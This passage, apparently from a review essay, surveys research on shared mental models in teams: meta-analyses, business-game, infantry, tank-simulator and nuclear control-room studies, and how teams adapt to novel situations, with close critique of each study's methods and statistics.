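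If both measures follow a normal distribution, a relationship of this size means that when two teams are picked at random, the one with the higher score for cognition would also perform better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. That is useful, but it can't reliably predict how a particular team will do.

The 12% is an estimate for perfectly reliable measures. The correlation that researchers observed averaged 0.30, or 9% of the variance. Many of the underlying studies measured knowledge and performance at the same time, so the 12% can't be read as the share of performance that shared knowledge causes. Niler and colleagues acknowledge that performing well may lead teams to develop better cognition.

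The true correlation also varies by setting. Niler and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.16 and 0.54 in 80% of settings, which corresponds to 3% to 29% of the variance.

### Whether coordination carries the effect

The meta-analyses also allow a rough check on whether similar models affect performance only through team process. If they do, the correlation between models and performance should equal the correlation between models and process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. In the 2010 data, the correlation between models and process was 0.29. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus took the correlation between process and performance, also 0.29, from another meta-analysis. The product is 0.08, far below the 0.32 they found for shared mental models and performance.

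Their own regression supports a similar conclusion. Process and cohesion (how strongly members feel attached to the team) together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. The 2017 figures were about 12% and 17%. Across many studies, then, something other than measured process seems to connect members' knowledge with their team's results, whereas process fully mediated that link in the flight simulator.

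One possible reason is that implicit coordination is hard to observe. A rater can count requests and offers of help, but may not notice that a navigator chose the right moment to stay silent. If raters miss such behaviour, process will look less important than it is. Shared knowledge may also help in other ways, such as by improving each member's decisions or the team's confidence.

The results for different types of team suggest that the route depends on the work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus separated action teams from decision-making teams, whose members mainly pool information and choose, and from project teams, which combine both kinds of work. They expected shared mental models to predict performance best in action teams. The opposite happened:

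| Type of team | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 0.33 (15) | 0.25 (20) |
| Decision-making | 0.15 (6) | 0.40 (9) |
| Project | no estimate | 0.52 (3) |

In action teams, shared models were associated with better process, as the theory predicts. In decision-making teams, they were only weakly related to process but more closely related to performance. Committee members who understand a problem in the same way may reach a good decision because they understand it well, without needing to anticipate one another much.

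Project teams are the closest match to alignment teams, because they include research groups and engineering teams. Their average correlation of 0.52 is the highest in the table, but it is based on three correlations from only 100 teams. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.81, so the true average could be about the same as for action teams or much higher.

### Which teams depend on it most

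Niler and colleagues propose that team cognition matters most when a team has little else to help it coordinate. A clear leader can tell members what to do even if they understand the work differently. Members with similar backgrounds may find one another easy to follow from the first day. Without these supports, members have to rely more on shared knowledge, so that knowledge should predict performance better.

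The researchers derived specific predictions from this idea. The table's middle column shows the teams for which they expected a stronger correlation between cognition and performance, and the last column shows those for which they expected a weaker one.

| Feature of the team | Expected to be stronger | Expected to be weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social background, such as gender or age | Mixed: 0.42 (8) | Similar: 0.32 (12) |
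| Dependence on people outside the team | High: 0.41 (17) | Low: 0.32 (66) |
| Authority | No clear leader: 0.35 (74) | Formal leader: 0.28 (13) |
| Expertise | Varied: 0.29 (19) | Similar: 0.36 (7) |
| Time working together | Hours: 0.31 (30) | Years: 0.30 (9) |
| Schedule | Different times: 0.22 (6) | Same time: 0.36 (70) |
| Location | Dispersed: 0.27 (3) | Together: 0.35 (62) |

The first three predictions held. Expertise and time spent working together made no meaningful difference to the correlation. It was somewhat higher (0.38) in teams that had worked together for months, but it showed no steady trend from hours to years. Contrary to the prediction, the correlation was weaker in teams whose members worked at different times or in different places. The overall range, from 0.22 to 0.42, depends on small groups of studies at both ends.

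The evidence for the three successful predictions is also weaker than it looks. Niler and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful if one average fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the other. Dependence on outsiders is the only one of the three where each average falls outside the other's interval. With authority, for example, 0.28 lies outside the interval around 0.35, but 0.35 lies inside the wider interval around 0.28.

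The researchers then controlled for how each study had defined and measured team cognition. Social background and authority no longer explained variation between studies, although there were too few studies of social background to be sure. Dependence on outsiders fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two differences that contradicted the predictions, schedule and location, remained.

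The result for authority also depended on the measure. Among teams that reported how much they thought they agreed, cognition predicted performance better if the team had no clear leader (0.50 versus 0.35). Teams without a clear leader showed no such advantage when researchers measured the structure of members' knowledge. Members who think their team is doing well may also say they agree, and some of the studies measured performance by members' own ratings. The paper's counts are inconsistent here too, since this breakdown includes 59 correlations from teams with strong leaders and the main analysis includes only 13.

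Niler and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on dispersion. Teams that work apart leave written records, such as shared documents and chat logs, which may partly replace shared knowledge. Hospital shifts use patient records and whiteboards in a similar way, so that a nurse coming on duty can read what the last shift was thinking. Alternatively, teams that work side by side may have more urgent jobs. A surgical team, for example, has to be in the same room and has little time for discussion.

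The first explanation keeps the original idea that other supports can replace shared knowledge, but here the support is written records. It is plausible, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with the 2017 suggestion that shared models had become more important because teams were more widely distributed. A direct test could vary how much teams doing the same work write down. If the explanation is right, differences between members' models should matter less in teams with better records.

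## When the team shares a wrong model

Teams with more similar models perform better on average, but that average could include teams whose members agree on something false. The two friends who both thought the wedding started at three had no reason to check the invitation. If one had thought it started at four, they would probably have checked, even though both would still have been wrong.

Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen (2016), in *When shared cognition leads to closed minds*, tested whether agreement on an error discourages a team from questioning its work. They argue that members who hold different wrong models will notice that they disagree, discuss it and perhaps find their mistakes. Members who hold the same wrong model may think they are already right, and each one's belief reinforces the others'. Santos and colleagues call the result closed-mindedness, meaning that members ignore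 or resist information that conflicts with the team's beliefs. They treat it as a symptom of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the decline in critical judgement when group members feel pressure to conform.

Team members may share a wrong model without feeling any such pressure. They might have become confident because they saw that they agreed, or they might never have realized there was anything to discuss.

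The difference affects the remedy. Santos and colleagues recommend appointing a devil's advocate, who might unsettle a confident team. But if the team has never considered the right question, the devil's advocate would have to think of it. They also recommend discussing the team's ideas with an expert, which could help in either case.

### A business game with 68 teams

Santos and colleagues studied 319 people in 68 teams of employees, university students or both. The teams competed in the Global Management Challenge, a simulation in which each team runs a company and tries to achieve the highest share price. Each market had up to eight companies. Once a week for five weeks, the teams made decisions about marketing, production, staff, purchasing and finance, then received a report on the results.

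In week 3, the researchers measured each member's "temporal mental model", meaning their understanding of deadlines, pacing and the order of tasks. They used four statements about allocating time to each activity, agreeing on how long decisions take, planning each member's work, and making a plan for the week. Members rated how closely related the statements were in each of the six pairs. Similarity was the average correlation between teammates' ratings. Accuracy was based on how far members' ratings were from the average ratings of 12 past winners of the competition.

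In week 4, members answered 15 questions about team learning, such as whether they analysed errors together and explored different points of view. After week 5, the researchers collected members' ratings of how well the team had adapted to unexpected events, along with the final share price.

The relationship between similarity and learning depended on accuracy. Neither similarity nor accuracy predicted learning on its own, but adding the interaction between them to the analysis raised the explained variance in learning from 10% to 24%.

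When accuracy was low (one standard deviation below average), teams with more similar models reported less learning (slope −1.15). A one-standard-deviation difference in similarity (0.40) went with 0.46 points less learning on the seven-point scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation in learning. When accuracy was high, the slope was 0.45, which was not statistically significant.

The table shows how far learning would differ from that of a team with average similarity and accuracy, as predicted from the published coefficients for each combination of high or low similarity and accuracy. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

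| | Low accuracy | High accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low similarity | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| High similarity | −0.65 | +0.37 |

Learning drops only in teams whose models are both similar and inaccurate, as the hypothesis predicts. But the average learning score was 5.64 out of 7, so even these teams would score about 5. Their members would still tend to agree that they discussed errors and ideas, so "closed minds" is a rather strong description.

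### Problems with the evidence

The paper describes the interaction as negative, but the coefficient is 2.15, and only a positive value fits the slopes. The slopes differ by 1.60 over two standard deviations of accuracy (0.74), which implies a coefficient of 1.60/0.74, or 2.16. "Negative" is therefore a slip, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The direction of the accuracy score matters more. The original score ran from 0 (completely accurate) to 6 (completely inaccurate), and Santos and colleagues say they reversed it so that higher numbers meant greater accuracy. Yet they report an average of 1.04. If they reversed it by subtracting each score from 6, members missed the experts' ratings by almost five points on average, which is hardly possible on a seven-point scale. The average looks like an unreversed score, although they may have reversed it in some other way.

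If the regression used the unreversed scores, the finding would be the opposite, that similarity goes with less learning in the accurate teams. It probably used the reversed scores, because accurate models tend to resemble one another and the reported correlation between similarity and accuracy is positive, as it should be after a reversal. But that correlation is only 0.15, which is too small to settle the matter without the data.

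The two measures also capture different things, because the accuracy score counts differences in level that a correlation ignores. Suppose the experts rate three pairs 5, 6 and 7, and two teammates both rate them 3, 4 and 5. The teammates agree perfectly and order the pairs as the experts do, but each of their ratings is two points lower. They would count as similar and inaccurate, even though they may only be more cautious about using the top of the scale. *Adaptive Team Performance*, an experiment on teams with changing membership, calculates the distance between ratings as well as correlations.

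The past winners may not have been right either. Santos and colleagues admit that these people might have won despite poor models of timing. In their data, the correlation between accuracy and final share price was −0.05, so teams that thought like past winners did no better than others.

Averaging accuracy across a team can also hide whether any one member is accurate. If three teammates with identical models each miss the experts' ratings by 1.4 points, nobody on the team is close. A team with different models can have the same average if one member misses by 0.4 and the other two by 1.9. The second team might learn more because the more accurate member tells the others what they have wrong. Its advantage would then come from having someone who was nearly right, and a team whose members disagreed but were all wrong might learn much less.

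The researchers did not measure closed-mindedness directly. They had no record of ideas that members had rejected, and they relied on members' own reports of learning. Because they measured the models a week before they measured learning, it is less likely that learning in week 4 produced the models. But the analysis did not control for how much the teams already discussed their work, so a team's lack of reflection might explain both why it kept a wrong model and why it continued to discuss little.

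It is also unclear whether the loss of learning hurt the teams' performance. Learning had no significant direct correlation with share price (0.14 in the paper's table, −0.14 in its text). Santos and colleagues did find an indirect connection through adaptation. Teams that reported more learning also reported more adaptation, and teams that reported more adaptation had higher share prices. Learning and adaptation were strongly correlated (0.67), but the same members reported both in questionnaires. The researchers did not test whether similar, inaccurate teams ended with lower share prices.

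### Infantry sections under assessment

Lim and Klein tested a related prediction, that similar mental models would improve a team's performance more when those models were accurate. Independent assessors judged the teams' performance.

Each of Lim and Klein's 71 infantry sections was led by a sergeant and made up of conscripts with an average age of 19. The army assigned the soldiers to sections at random and gave every section the same training. Ten weeks after the sections formed, Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' models of taskwork and teamwork. Three weeks later, each section spent a day in the jungle on six exercises, which included laying an ambush, reacting to one and evacuating casualties. Assessors rated how efficiently and how well the section carried out each exercise.

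Similarity and accuracy both correlated with performance:

| Model | Similarity and performance | Accuracy and performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskwork | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The three battalions had different trainers and assessors, so Lim and Klein controlled for battalion. Taskwork similarity and accuracy then explained a further 19% of the variance in performance, and the two teamwork scores explained 10% when analysed separately.

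When the analysis included both taskwork scores, similarity became the stronger predictor (standardized coefficient of 0.32, against 0.19 for accuracy). The accuracy result was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction. The simple correlations therefore don't establish that accuracy mattered more.

Lim and Klein found no interaction between similarity and accuracy for either model. Their taskwork coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity went with performance 0.30 points higher on the seven-point scale when accuracy was low, and 0.37 points higher when accuracy was high. Similarity was thus about as useful to relatively inaccurate sections as to accurate ones.

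A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the low-accuracy figure between zero and 0.6 points. Similarity might not have helped the less accurate sections, but it seems unlikely to have harmed them much.

The two studies could both be right, because they measured different outcomes. Soldiers who share a mediocre plan for an ambush can carry it out together and have no time to look for a better one, whereas a business team has a week to question its plan. Agreement might therefore help at first but do harm later, when the team keeps repeating a mistake. Lim and Klein assessed each section on a single day, so they would have missed this later harm.

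### Why the effect is hard to detect

Teams with similar but very inaccurate models are rare in both samples. Accurate models must be similar to each other, so accuracy and similarity scores tend to rise together, even though similar models can be wrong. In Lim and Klein's study, the correlation between the two scores was 0.57 for taskwork and 0.53 for teamwork.

If the taskwork scores were normally distributed, about 11 of the 71 sections would have had above-average similarity and below-average accuracy. Probably none would have been more than one standard deviation from average on both. The weaker correlation in the business game implies about 15 such teams out of 68, with only about one more than a standard deviation from average on both. So each study's estimate for teams that strongly share a wrong model is largely extrapolated from milder cases.

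"Wrong" is also relative in Lim and Klein's study. The soldiers had all had the same training, so a section with low accuracy had a less accurate model than other trained sections, but did not necessarily hold a false belief that would ruin the mission.

Lim and Klein were surprised to find no interaction and suggested that such effects are often hard to detect, partly because the analysis multiplies two imperfect scores. If 70% of the variation in each score is real and the scores are unrelated, only 49% of the variation in their product is real.

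Sample size makes this worse. Suppose an interaction accounts for 2% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. Researchers would need about 390 teams for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. With 70 teams, the chance would be about one in five, so Lim and Klein could easily have missed a modest interaction.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the interactions they detect. With about 70 teams, an interaction can pass the usual significance test only if it appears to account for at least about 7% of the remaining variance. The interaction in the business game accounted for about 16%. It may be real, but a larger study would probably find a smaller effect.

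### Evidence from other teams

Several other studies support the view that accuracy matters, but they don't show that similarity does harm. *Relationships among team ability composition, team mental models, and team performance* (Edwards, Day and colleagues, 2006) found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did in pairs learning a complex task. Cognitive ability may explain part of this advantage. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams in a simulated search and capture task, teams with higher average cognitive ability had both more accurate and more similar models. Able people might also perform better for reasons unrelated to the accuracy or similarity of their models.

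Mathieu and colleagues' 2005 flight simulator study did find an interaction between the similarity and quality of models of teamwork, in which the best teams shared high-quality models. This could mean that similarity helps teams more when their models are accurate, or that it hurts teams whose models are inaccurate. To tell which, a researcher has to compare teams with inaccurate models and see whether those with more similar models do worse, because both explanations fit the finding about the best teams.

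In *Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance*, Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues (2011) also found that similarity and accuracy interacted. They filmed 31 pairs, each a trainee anaesthetist and a nurse, putting a simulated patient under general anaesthesia. Two expert anaesthetists scored the pairs' performance with a checklist. With so few pairs, the size of any interaction is very uncertain.

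Among pairs with dissimilar models in the study, those that monitored each other more performed worse. One possible explanation is that a nurse who expects a different next step than the doctor does may misread what the doctor is doing and distract the doctor by stepping in at the wrong moment. The study does not establish that this happened.

Dissimilar models were also a disadvantage in an earlier study of the business game. In *A temporal common ground for learning*, Santos, Uitdewilligen and Passos (2015) followed 67 teams over five rounds and found that, on average, teams that engaged in more learning did not improve faster. More learning was associated with greater improvement when members had similar models of the task and its timing, and with less improvement when their models were dissimilar. Similarity in their models of the team made no significant difference.

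In the 2016 study, teams with inaccurate models reported more learning when their members' models differed, but according to the 2015 results, teams with different models may gain little from that learning, or even be harmed by it. Members who disagree about how long a task takes may discuss an error at length and still leave with incompatible plans. The 2015 analysis did not separate accurate from inaccurate teams, so it cannot show whether a team with a wrong model is better off when its members disagree. The two samples are almost the same size and come from the same competition, so they may overlap.

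Similar models of timing can be useful in themselves. In *Time for temporal team mental models*, Mohammed, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) found that this similarity predicted team performance even after accounting for taskwork and teamwork models, and more strongly when they measured the models later in a team's life. In *Shared mental models and shared temporal cognitions*, a thesis on teams in the Global Management Challenge, Santos (2016) reports that teams with more similar models were more creative and that this creativity helped explain their effectiveness. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that shared models make teams closed-minded.

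### How strong the case for harm is

There is good reason to think a shared error can hurt a team, because accuracy often predicts performance. The evidence that agreement makes the error worse is much weaker. It comes mainly from the 2016 business game, where agreement appeared to harm reported learning and the accuracy scores are questionable. Lim and Klein's results make it unlikely that agreeing on a wrong model does large, immediate harm to performance in infantry sections, but it could still do smaller or slower harm.

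An experiment could test the idea more directly by giving teams false information. In some teams, every member would receive the same false account of the task. In others, each member would receive a different false account, so that nobody began with the right answer. Researchers could use recordings to count how often members questioned their assumptions, and use the task to measure how soon they found the error. If the hypothesis is right, teams with the same false account should question their assumptions less often and take longer to find the error.

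The experimenters could also vary how quickly and clearly teams get feedback. A team that misunderstands a machine may find out as soon as it presses the wrong button, whether or not its members disagreed beforehand. Agreement on a wrong model should do more harm when results arrive late or have several possible explanations, because disagreement is then one of the few signs that something is wrong.

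## What happens when the situation is new

In an experiment with student tank platoons, shared mental models predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, tested 79 three-member platoons of undergraduates in a simple tank simulator. The way the teams communicated also predicted performance more strongly in the novel environments.

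The researchers also varied the briefings teams received from their leaders and the training they received in team interaction, which taught members how to work together on this particular task. Both affected members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance.

The simulated environment was novel, but the students still had to run a tank platoon, so what they had learned about working together could remain useful. For example, platoon members who report an enemy before anyone asks can do that on any terrain.

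The quality of a team's mental model can predict performance more strongly in a novel environment even if novelty also hurts teams with good models. Suppose that teams with good models score 80 in a routine environment and 65 in a novel one, while teams with poor models score 75 and 45. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 20, so model quality is a better predictor of performance in the novel environment. The gap could grow like this if teams with a poor understanding can get by on practice in familiar conditions.

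These models covered the processes the teams needed to perform well. Later papers classify them differently. *Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2019), an article on changing membership, treats them as models of how the team interacts, whereas *The Effect of a Concept Mapping Intervention on Shared Cognition* (Santos, Uitdewilligen and colleagues, 2021) describes them as task models. It matters which is right because, when a team's surroundings change, knowledge of how to work together probably remains more useful than knowledge of the old surroundings.

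At least one later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, 62 three-person teams of Chinese university students played a card game, and their shared models no longer predicted performance when the environment was uncertain. This may be because players who can't predict the next card gain little from understanding the game in the same way, whereas an unfamiliar battlefield may be easier to reason about.

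### Why a shared routine can outlast its reasons

A team that adopts a routine because it works may rigidly keep it after conditions have changed. Researchers call this strategic persistence, which Santos and colleagues describe as sticking with a once-successful strategy despite evidence that it no longer works. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019), a theoretical paper, describes the problem as one of fit, in which a team's mental model may no longer match the situation when its task changes.

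A hypothetical control-room crew has learned that when the water level in a tank falls, the pump that fills it has usually stopped, so they restart the pump. This works for years, until a pipe below the tank begins to leak. The pump is running normally, and turning it up only sends more water out through the leak.

Someone working alone could drop the habit after seeing it fail. A crew member also has to consider teammates who still expect the usual response, because implicit coordination depends on people acting predictably. If one operator shuts off the pump while another opens a valve that depends on it, they may cause a new problem. An operator might therefore keep to a routine that he or she already doubts, because it seems safer than being the first to break it.

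This argument applies best to a fixed sequence of actions. If crew members share an understanding of why the routine works, they can work out what a leak would do even if they have never seen one. The tank result is compatible with the worry about rigidity if the students had learned something general about working together, but the experiment did not compare that kind of understanding with a memorized drill.

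### How a team updates its model

Updating a shared model takes more steps than updating one person's. In the control room, the steps might go like this:

1. **Notice the change.** An operator sees that the level is falling although the pump is running.
2. **Question the old model.** The operator takes this as evidence against the usual explanation, instead of assuming that the gauge is faulty.
3. **Revise it.** The operator concludes that water is escaping and that more pumping will waste it.
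4. **Share the revision.** The operator tells the others, one of whom may be about to turn the pump up. They need the reason as well as the instruction, or they may go back to the old routine at the next alarm.

Between the third step and the fourth, members' models are less similar than they were before the change. Unless everyone notices the change at once, a team has to go through a period of disagreement to adapt. A researcher who measured similarity then would give the crew a low score, even though one member had just understood the problem.

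Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu introduced the idea of mental model updating in *Mental model updating and team adaptation* (2013), defining it as the extent to which members revise their models in response to a change in the task. In their laboratory study, teams that updated more performed better after the change. The new patterns of interaction that teams developed could account for this, which suggests that a revised understanding helps only once members change how they work.

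One laboratory study found no evidence that teams with more similar or more accurate models at the start updated them more. A single study is a weak basis for concluding that there is no relationship, but the result does not support the idea that a team that understands its present task well will be quick to revise that understanding. It also does not support the fear that teams with similar models cling to them.

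The card game offers a clue about the last of the four steps. Teams rewarded for cooperating did better than teams whose members competed. The researchers think this is because cooperation helped members update their shared models, while competition prevented them from doing so. A player who realizes that the game has changed has little reason to tell a rival.

### Drawing a map together

Santos and colleagues tried to prepare teams to update their mental models. They studied 44 three-person teams in an emergency management simulation in which the task changed partway through. Their intervention had members work together on one concept map, a diagram of the task, to build their mental models rather than measure them. To agree on a diagram, members have to explain their thinking and resolve contradictions. They may also realize that more than one strategy could work, which should make it easier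 to give up the current one.

The researchers separated two parts of adaptation. Transition adaptation is the immediate drop in performance after a change, and reacquisition adaptation is how fast performance then recovers. One team can do better on the first and another on the second. Suppose two teams both score 80 before a change. The first team falls to 50 and then gains 6 points a round, while the second falls only to 65 but gains 2 points a round. The second team looks more adaptable for four rounds, and the first overtakes it in the fifth.

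Concept mapping helped teams recover, and better task models explained at least part of the benefit. The paper's abstract lists no such benefit for the initial drop. This is a little surprising, because a team has no time to develop new knowledge just after a change, so preparation might be expected to help most then.

A later analysis of the same data suggested that the exercise worked only for teams whose task models became highly accurate. Drawing a map together could presumably also lead a team to agree on a mistake. But the analysis grouped teams by how accurate their models turned out to be, so those with accurate models might have been more capable from the start and have recovered well without a map.

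### Crews in nuclear control rooms

Student teams usually have a few hours to learn a task. Nuclear power plant operators know theirs thoroughly, so they are a better test of how an experienced team responds to an unusual situation.

Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004), in *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance*, observed 14 control-room crews as they monitored the plant, carried out routine procedures and dealt with nonroutine events. Higher- and lower-performing crews behaved similarly during monitoring and routine work, but during nonroutine events they differed in how they collected information and developed a shared model.

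This result concerns how crews build a model during an event, whereas most of the studies described so far measured how similar members' existing models were. All of these operators were highly trained, so they probably knew much the same things about the plant. The crews differed in how they put together a situation model.

Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009), in *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, looked more closely at how crews talk during a crisis. They coded the words and actions of 61 licensed operators in 14 crews during the first 15 minutes of a scripted emergency in an exact replica of the operators' own control room. Software then searched the records for recurring patterns of interaction.

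The control-room results favoured flexibility. The better crews showed fewer patterns than average ones, and their patterns were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back and forth. The opposite result was also plausible, because an earlier study had found that better air transport crews varied their communication less. That finding favours training crews to respond in a standard way, though a standard response may fail as a crisis develops.

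When the researchers went back to the recordings after their main analysis, they noticed that weaker crews let the written emergency protocol determine how they read the event and waited passively for information. The stronger crews consulted the protocol too, but they treated it as an aid and also talked to one another in ways that it didn't call for. This looks very much like the difference between following a routine and understanding it, although the researchers had not set out to test for it.

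The evidence is weak. The difference in the number of patterns had a *p*-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and all the operators were men from a single plant. Stachowski and colleagues also compared crews only with one another during a crisis, so their results don't show whether the same brevity would distinguish good crews on an ordinary day. Both control-room studies involved 14 crews and shared an author, so they may not be independent.

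Fewer interaction patterns don't show that the better crews relied less on shared models either, since implicit coordination also takes fewer exchanges. The better crews were also more directive and included fewer people in each exchange. A leader who gives short, clear orders may be replacing shared knowledge or drawing on it, and counting interactions can't show which.

### Moving to a different city

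Control-room crews have to keep a plant safe throughout, but a project team may find that its strategy no longer suits its aims, even though the aims still stand. In *Building Team Adaptive Capacity*, Randall, Resick and DeChurch (2011) put 74 three-person teams in this situation using a city management simulation. Each team first ran a new city that needed to grow. The researchers then abruptly moved the team to an established city that needed revitalizing, and measured how effective the team's decisions were by that city's population after 24 simulated months.

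Some teams received "sensegiving", in which someone outside the team tried to shape how members understood the new situation. This amounts to telling a story that connects the important facts, so that members see how their options are related. Sensegiving led teams to develop better models of strategy, meaning the priorities and the trade-offs between options. These models and sharing information both helped teams adjust their strategy to the second city. Both findings account for the teams' earlier performance, which makes it less likely that good teams simply remained good.

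Sensegiving relies on an outsider who understands the new situation. Advisers in an experiment have an advantage because the researchers designed the city. An adviser who misread the city would presumably have spread the mistake to every team member at once.

In the earlier SimCity study by Resick, Murase and colleagues, teams with accurate mental models recovered from an earthquake fastest when their members' models were dissimilar. Burke and colleagues (2006) therefore go too far in claiming that without similar mental models "adaptive team performance is not possible", a claim Randall and colleagues quote in presenting their hypotheses. The students in the SimCity study all faced the same disaster and could see which services had failed, so they may have needed less agreement than teams that had to choose a new direction.

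### Practising disruption

If teams tend to become attached to one way of coordinating, a trainer could prevent them from settling on one. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested this with 26 teams flying a simulated drone. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Procedural training**, the most traditional, teaches a set way of doing the task.
- **Cross-training**, described earlier, aims to build shared knowledge of one another's jobs.
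- **Perturbation training** constrains how members can interact while they are still learning, so that they have to find other ways to coordinate. A trainer might, for example, block the usual channel between two members so that they have to pass messages through the third.

Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how it adapted to new situations. Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of these three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the remaining test, and teams with procedural training were the least adaptive.

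Cross-training significantly increased members' shared knowledge of teamwork, as intended, but the cross-trained teams did not cope best overall. According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke found this somewhat surprising because cross-training is so common that many people assume it is the best way to make a team adaptable.

Shared knowledge may still help in new situations, since the cross-trained teams in the experiment adapted better than those with procedural training. The 26 teams were divided among three conditions, so each condition had only eight or nine. In a simple comparison between two groups of that size, the averages have to differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a modest advantage for either method could easily have gone undetected.

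The researchers attribute the benefit to the similarity between practice and test, since perturbation training exposes teams to the kind of variation in coordination that they will need later. If so, it should help most when a new situation changes how members have to coordinate. For example, a drone team that has practised working around a broken radio link would be better prepared for another broken link than for a mission whose purpose has changed.

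Having been through a change may not be enough to help a team adapt to a new one. *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 504 participants in 144 teams, which found no benefit for teams with experience of adapting over teams without it. Whether members had gained their experience in the same team or elsewhere also made no difference. The researchers suggest that working together provides useful resources whether conditions are routine or not. In perturbation training, by contrast, the trainer chooses the disruptions and introduces them before the team's habits are established.

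### When the members change

A team can also face a new situation when its members change but its task stays the same. *Adaptive Team Performance* examines this in an experiment that Bedwell first described in a 2012 dissertation, *Facilitating Adaptive Team Performance*. 165 students in 60 teams staffed the waiting room of a simulated emergency department. One member answered patients and voicemails, another kept records, and a third processed insurance claims and complaints.

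Halfway through, 15 teams lost the member who handled claims, without a replacement. Another 15 had a member replaced by someone who had just done the same simulation with a different team. The other 30 teams did not change. Half had three members and half had two, so that Bedwell could compare each changed team with an intact team of the same size. Teams then had up to five minutes to plan before they filled in the mental model questionnaires and continued.

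Three-person teams that stayed intact adapted better than teams with a replacement, even though the newcomers already knew the task. The two groups did not differ in how similar their members' models were, whether of the task, the interaction or one another, so a mismatch between the newcomer's model and everyone else's does not seem to explain the result. The newcomers may have disrupted something the questionnaires did not capture, such as the timing of a handover.

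Teams that lost a member had less similar models of the task and of how to interact than intact pairs did, but only when Bedwell scored similarity by the distance between ratings. In exploratory analyses, teams also adapted better when members agreed about one another's personalities. However, the trait that mattered was agreeableness under one scoring method and neuroticism under the other, so neither result deserves much weight.

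*Team coordination dynamics* (2010), a study of drone teams, found that "mixed" teams, whose members had no long history of working together, adapted better than intact teams when they met obstacles called roadblocks. Perhaps people who are new to each other have fewer habits to abandon. However, teams with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks, so looser coordination is probably not the whole explanation.

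Newcomers faced different situations in the two experiments. The emergency department teams had to continue a familiar job minutes after losing or gaining a colleague, so the change in membership was the disruption. The drone teams had to deal with obstacles none of them expected. A new member might well slow a team down at first and make it more flexible later, but neither experiment tracked the same teams long enough to show both effects.

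### Novel or ambiguous

A situation is ambiguous if the available cues fit several interpretations. It is novel if the team has no established way of dealing with it. Ambiguity and novelty often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur alone.

In the control room, a falling water level with a running pump could mean a leak or a faulty gauge. If the crew has seen both many times, the situation is ambiguous but familiar, and they need a cue to tell the two apart, such as the reading on a second gauge. Now suppose engineers replace the pump with a new type and tell everyone exactly how it differs. The change is unambiguous, but the crew still has to work out new routines.

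If all the operators have learned to read a falling level as a stopped pump, their similar models may lead them all to overlook the gauge. But similar models should help with the new pump, because everyone knows what has changed and the main difficulty is agreeing on a new way of working.

Researchers do not always distinguish novelty from ambiguity. Simulated emergencies usually combine an unusual event with unclear readings, so the better crews in the study by Waller and colleagues may have been resolving an ambiguity when they collected information differently. The emergency in the later study was probably not entirely novel, since the crews had a written protocol to consult. The "uncertain" card game may have been neither novel nor ambiguous if its players knew the rules and could read their cards but could not predict the next one.

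### Three kinds of novelty

These studies also use "novel" for situations that have little in common. The table separates three kinds and gives an invented control room example of each.

| What is new | Example | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event, under known rules | A familiar pump fails during an unfamiliar combination of alarms | Tank platoons, control-room crises and drone missions |
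| The rules themselves | A new type of pump responds differently to the same controls | Studies of model updating and concept mapping, and partly the move to a second city |
| The problem | Every gauge reads normal, but the crew suspects that the plant has a danger nobody has thought to measure | Almost none |

Most of the evidence concerns **new events under known rules**, where a team's existing model should still be largely right and members have to apply it to an unfamiliar case. Shared models are most likely to help with this kind of novelty. The tank experiment is a good example. Marks and colleagues changed the environment, but a member who understood how the platoon worked did not have to unlearn anything.

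When **the rules change**, part of the team's model becomes wrong. The results of the updating study suggest that revising the model then matters more than having started with a good one. The two cities are a borderline case, because moving to an established city changed which strategies worked, but the teams were still managing a city in the same simulation. Only a handful of these studies exist, all with teams of students or other volunteers who had used the old rules for a few hours at most. A group that has spent ten years on a method may find it much harder to give up.

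There is almost no evidence about **problems that nobody has yet defined**, partly because of how researchers study adaptation. They usually have a team practise a task until it has some mastery, then change something and compare performance before and after, so they must decide in advance what will change and what counts as doing well. Many of these papers also adopt Burke and colleagues' definition of team adaptation, which refers to a response to a "salient cue" that leads to a "functional outcome". An undefined problem may offer no salient cue, and team members may disagree about which outcomes would be functional.

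Research on how teams handle unknown situations tends to take place in settings where someone else knows the answer. In *Adaptive Team Behaviors for Coping with Unexpected and Unknown Situations*, Ritz studied eight control-room teams in Switzerland during their annual training on the plant's simulator. A simulated event can be completely unknown to the crew, but an instructor has to choose and program it.

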